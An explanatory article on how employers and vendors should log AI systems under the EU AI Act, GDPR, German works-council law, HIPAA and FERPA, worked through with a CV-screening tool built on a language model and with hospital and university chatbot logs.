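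A private employer's tool can also stay exempt from the high-risk rules for longer. If the vendor sells the first copy in November 2027, it can keep selling the same model without meeting those rules until it significantly changes the design. Vendors update most software often, so there will probably be disputes about which updates count as significant. An employer buying a tool now should write the logging requirements into the contract instead of relying on the Act.

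Late technical standards are one reason for the postponement. The standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, was still a draft in 2025. Following a standard creates a legal presumption of compliance only once the Commission has published the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, so a vendor should check there before claiming that presumption. Meanwhile, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has issued its own guide to record-keeping.

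### Logging a recruitment tool

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) presents 488 questions that help vendors of such tools check their compliance, including 63 about record-keeping. The researchers worked with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo and haven't yet tested the questions in user studies. They leave the answers to each vendor, so the answers below are one reasonable set for the manufacturer's tool.

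The tool extracts facts from each CV, and a language model made by another company compares them with the job description and gives a score from 0 to 100. If 400 people apply, the top 40 go to a recruiter, who decides whom to interview.

If a CV-screening tool logs only the score, time and version for each event, some mistakes can't be found from the log. Suppose a CV has two columns, and the tool misses the one that lists five years of relevant work. The applicant scores 41 and never reaches the recruiter, but the log entries all look normal. To find the mistake, somebody has to compare the CV with the text the tool extracted from it. The log therefore needs the extracted text, but it can link to the CV in the applicant's file instead of storing another copy.

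Punzi and colleagues also ask who can read, query and export the logs, which are different powers. A recruiter who can read only the applications for one vacancy can do limited harm, but one who can query every CV could look up a neighbour. In this table, "overseer" means the person the employer assigns to human oversight.

| Record | Read | Query | Export |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores, versions and decisions | Recruiter, for their own vacancies | Overseer | Compliance officer |
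| CVs and extracted text | Recruiter, for their own vacancies; overseer, for flagged cases | Nobody | Compliance officer, for a named case |
| Changes to prompts, models and cut-offs | Overseer and compliance officer | Internal audit | Internal audit |
| Alerts, suspensions and incidents | Overseer and compliance officer | Compliance officer | Compliance officer, for the vendor or an authority |

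Administrators also have to decide whether to log every borderline decision or only totals. Logging them all is easy, but someone also needs to review them. If the 40th applicant scores 71.2 and the 41st scores 71.1, the language model might easily reverse their order on a second run. The overseer could read the ten applications on each side of the cut-off without being told which ones the tool chose.

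Changes to the language model are harder to log. The model's maker has to give the vendor only fairly general information, though regulators can get much fuller documentation. If the model's behaviour changes but its name doesn't, the log will still show the same version. To detect such changes, the vendor could rescore the same 50 invented CVs every week, much as Stanford reruns its test sets. The Act also requires a written agreement between the vendor and the model's maker, which could include advance notice of updates.

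The log should also cover the employer's own response. Suppose an alert about age bias arrives at 9:00 on Monday and the overseer suspends the tool at 15:00 on Tuesday. From these two entries, an authority can calculate the 30-hour delay and compare it with the duty to act "without undue delay". The employer can also use them to find the applicants the tool scored in between, whose applications a person should now read.

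### What data-protection law allows in the log

The AI Act leaves data-protection law in force, mainly the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers almost any information about an identifiable person. The GDPR still covers records that use applicant numbers instead of names if somebody can link the numbers to the names.

The employer needs a lawful basis for keeping the logs. Consent is a weak basis, because a person who wants a job can't easily refuse. From December 2027, the employer will be able to rely on its legal duty under the AI Act. Until then, it will probably have to rely on its "legitimate interests" and show that the applicants' interests don't outweigh its own. Public authorities can't use legitimate interests for their official tasks, so they need another basis, such as the need to carry out a task that the law gives them.

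Purpose limitation restricts later uses of the data. For example, the log might show that one recruiter spends 20 seconds on each application. The employer can use such times to check whether recruiters in general are accepting the shortlist without reading it. Using them to decide who gets a bonus would be a new purpose, which the employer would have to justify separately.

Minimisation means collecting only what the purpose requires. The log doesn't have to include applicants' photographs or home addresses. Data on ethnicity or disability is harder to decide on, because the employer needs it to test for some kinds of bias, a problem the British benefits department didn't solve. The European Union now lets deployers as well as providers use such data for bias testing if no other data would work. They must restrict and document access, and delete the data once they have corrected the bias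 or the retention period ends. They also can't share it with "other parties", which seems to rule out sending it to the vendor, even though the vendor may know best how to run the test.

Applicants can ask for a copy of their data, and the employer normally has a month to reply. The copy would include the score and the extracted text, so the applicant whose CV had two columns could find the error. In 2023, after a customer of a Finnish bank asked which employees had looked at their account, the EU's Court of Justice held that people can learn when and why staff consulted their data, but not usually the employees' names. An audit log should therefore record the reason for each search, or the employer may be unable to answer such a request.

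Logs can also be evidence against the employer. In another 2023 case, about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the company receiving the score "draws strongly" on it. The GDPR allows such decisions only under strict conditions. If logs show that recruiters never looked beyond the tool's shortlist in 50 vacancies, the employer would struggle to argue that a person decided to reject the other applicants.

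### Keeping logs for audit and deleting them on time

An auditor would like the employer to keep everything, but the GDPR requires the employer to delete personal data it no longer needs. The AI Act doesn't fully settle this conflict. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must keep logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other laws, "in particular" data-protection law, provide otherwise.

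For rejected applicants in Germany, the two laws are fairly easy to reconcile. Suppose the tool scores someone on 10 February 2028 and the employer rejects them on 1 March. The applicant normally has two months to claim compensation for discrimination and another three months to sue, so a lawsuit could begin as late as 1 August. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs ends on 10 August. The employer could delete the file on 1 September, which leaves a few weeks for court papers to arrive.

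The annual audit is harder to reconcile with deleting files six months after each rejection. An auditor who arrives on 15 January 2029 couldn't examine the files of anyone the employer rejected in the first half of 2028. The employer could keep every CV for 18 months, but that would mainly be for the auditor's convenience.

It would do better to check the records before it deletes them. Each quarter, reviewers could compare 50 random CVs with the extracted text and record the result without names, for example "3 of 50 had a job missing". By January, the auditor would have results for 200 applications. The auditor couldn't recheck the deleted records, so they should sit in on one quarterly review and repeat some of its checks.

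Different records can also have different deletion dates. The employer could delete CVs and extracted text after six months, keep scores with applicant numbers for a year if it needs them to compare seasons, and then keep only monthly totals. It can keep a record of changes to prompts and cut-offs for as long as the tool is in use, because that record contains little personal data. The vendor must keep its technical documentation for ten years after the tool goes on the market.

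Exported copies have to be deleted as well. If the compliance officer exports 400 applications to a spreadsheet in August and the system deletes the originals in September, the spreadsheet still contains them. Every export needs an owner and an expiry date. If the employer also uses ChatGPT or Claude, it has to set the retention periods for those products separately.

Applicants can ask the employer to erase their data, but the employer can keep records it needs to meet a legal duty or defend a claim. If an applicant sues, the employer should pause deletion for everyone who applied for the same job. A claim of age discrimination depends on how the tool scored the other 399 applicants, so the claimant's file alone would be of little use to either side.

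### Employees and works councils

According to the European Commission, an employer must inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. The employer must also tell job applicants when it uses such a system on them. Employees who apply for internal posts are clearly among the affected workers. Recruiters are less obviously covered because the system doesn't assess them, but its logs record every decision they make when using it.

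German employees have a stronger right. They can elect a works council, and an employer needs the council's agreement before it introduces technology "designed" to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court interprets this to include any technology that could be used for monitoring, whatever the employer intends, and has applied the rule even to attendance lists in ordinary spreadsheet software. Almost any log that identifies users would be covered. If the employer and the council can't agree, a conciliation board decides.

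In January 2024, a Hamburg labour court rejected a works council's attempt to stop employees from using ChatGPT through their private accounts. The employer couldn't see what happened in those accounts, so it couldn't use them for monitoring. A company workspace that reports each person's message count would probably have needed the council's agreement. Some employers may leave staff on private accounts to avoid negotiations, but they would then have no logs if something went wrong.

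For the recruitment tool, an agreement could list every log field that identifies a recruiter and ban the use of those fields in appraisals. It could also require a works council member to be present when anyone examines an individual recruiter's decisions. German law lets the council bring in an outside expert, at the employer's cost, when it has to assess AI. The council also has a say over guidelines for selecting staff, including those that an AI system draws up.

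Negotiations with a works council can take months, especially if the employer buys the tool before showing it to the council. The council's approval doesn't make excessive logging lawful. In December 2024, the Court of Justice ruled that agreements between employers and works councils must comply with the GDPR, and that courts can fully review whether they do. Public universities and agencies in Germany have staff councils instead, under separate federal and state laws.

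### Two American tests for browsing logs

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR, so an administrator's right to read AI logs depends heavily on what the logs contain. The main federal law on health data is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). Its minimum-necessary standard requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to limit their use of patients' information to what the purpose requires. Hospitals must also identify which staff need access, what kinds of information they need and what conditions apply.

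Suppose a hospital administrator wants to browse a month of chatbot logs to see how doctors use the tool. The hospital should refuse, because the logs are full of patients' details and a chart of topics would answer the question. The administrator has a much stronger case if they run the quality programme and want to know whether AI summaries omit allergies. Checking for omissions requires both the summaries and the patients' records, but a sample of 50 may be enough. HIPAA exempts disclosures to a clinician for treatment from its minimum necessary standard, but this exemption doesn't cover an administrator who isn't treating anyone.

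The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) covers student records at schools and universities that receive US federal education funding. They can show a student's records to a school official without the student's consent if the official has a "legitimate educational interest". Each university defines this term in its annual notice to students, usually to mean that the official needs the record to do their job. The university must also use reasonable methods to prevent officials from seeing records in which they have no such interest.

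It isn't settled which chatbot logs count as education records, but a log that the university keeps under a student's name, such as a series of tutoring sessions, probably does. If it does, a dean curious about what students ask would fail the test, because no part of the dean's job requires reading their chats. An adviser handling a complaint that the chatbot gave a student the wrong deadline would pass, but only for that student's record.

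Under FERPA, an official's access depends mainly on whether their job requires the record, while HIPAA also limits how much of it they can see. Once an adviser has a legitimate interest in a student's record, FERPA has no separate minimum-necessary rule to stop them from reading a year of chats when they need a single chat. A university can add such a rule to its own policy.

Neither law protects the employee who typed the prompt. If a nurse asks the hospital's chatbot how to complain about a supervisor and mentions no patient, HIPAA doesn't stop an administrator from reading the question. In Germany, the works council could have negotiated a ban on administrators reading such questions before the hospital switched the chatbot on.
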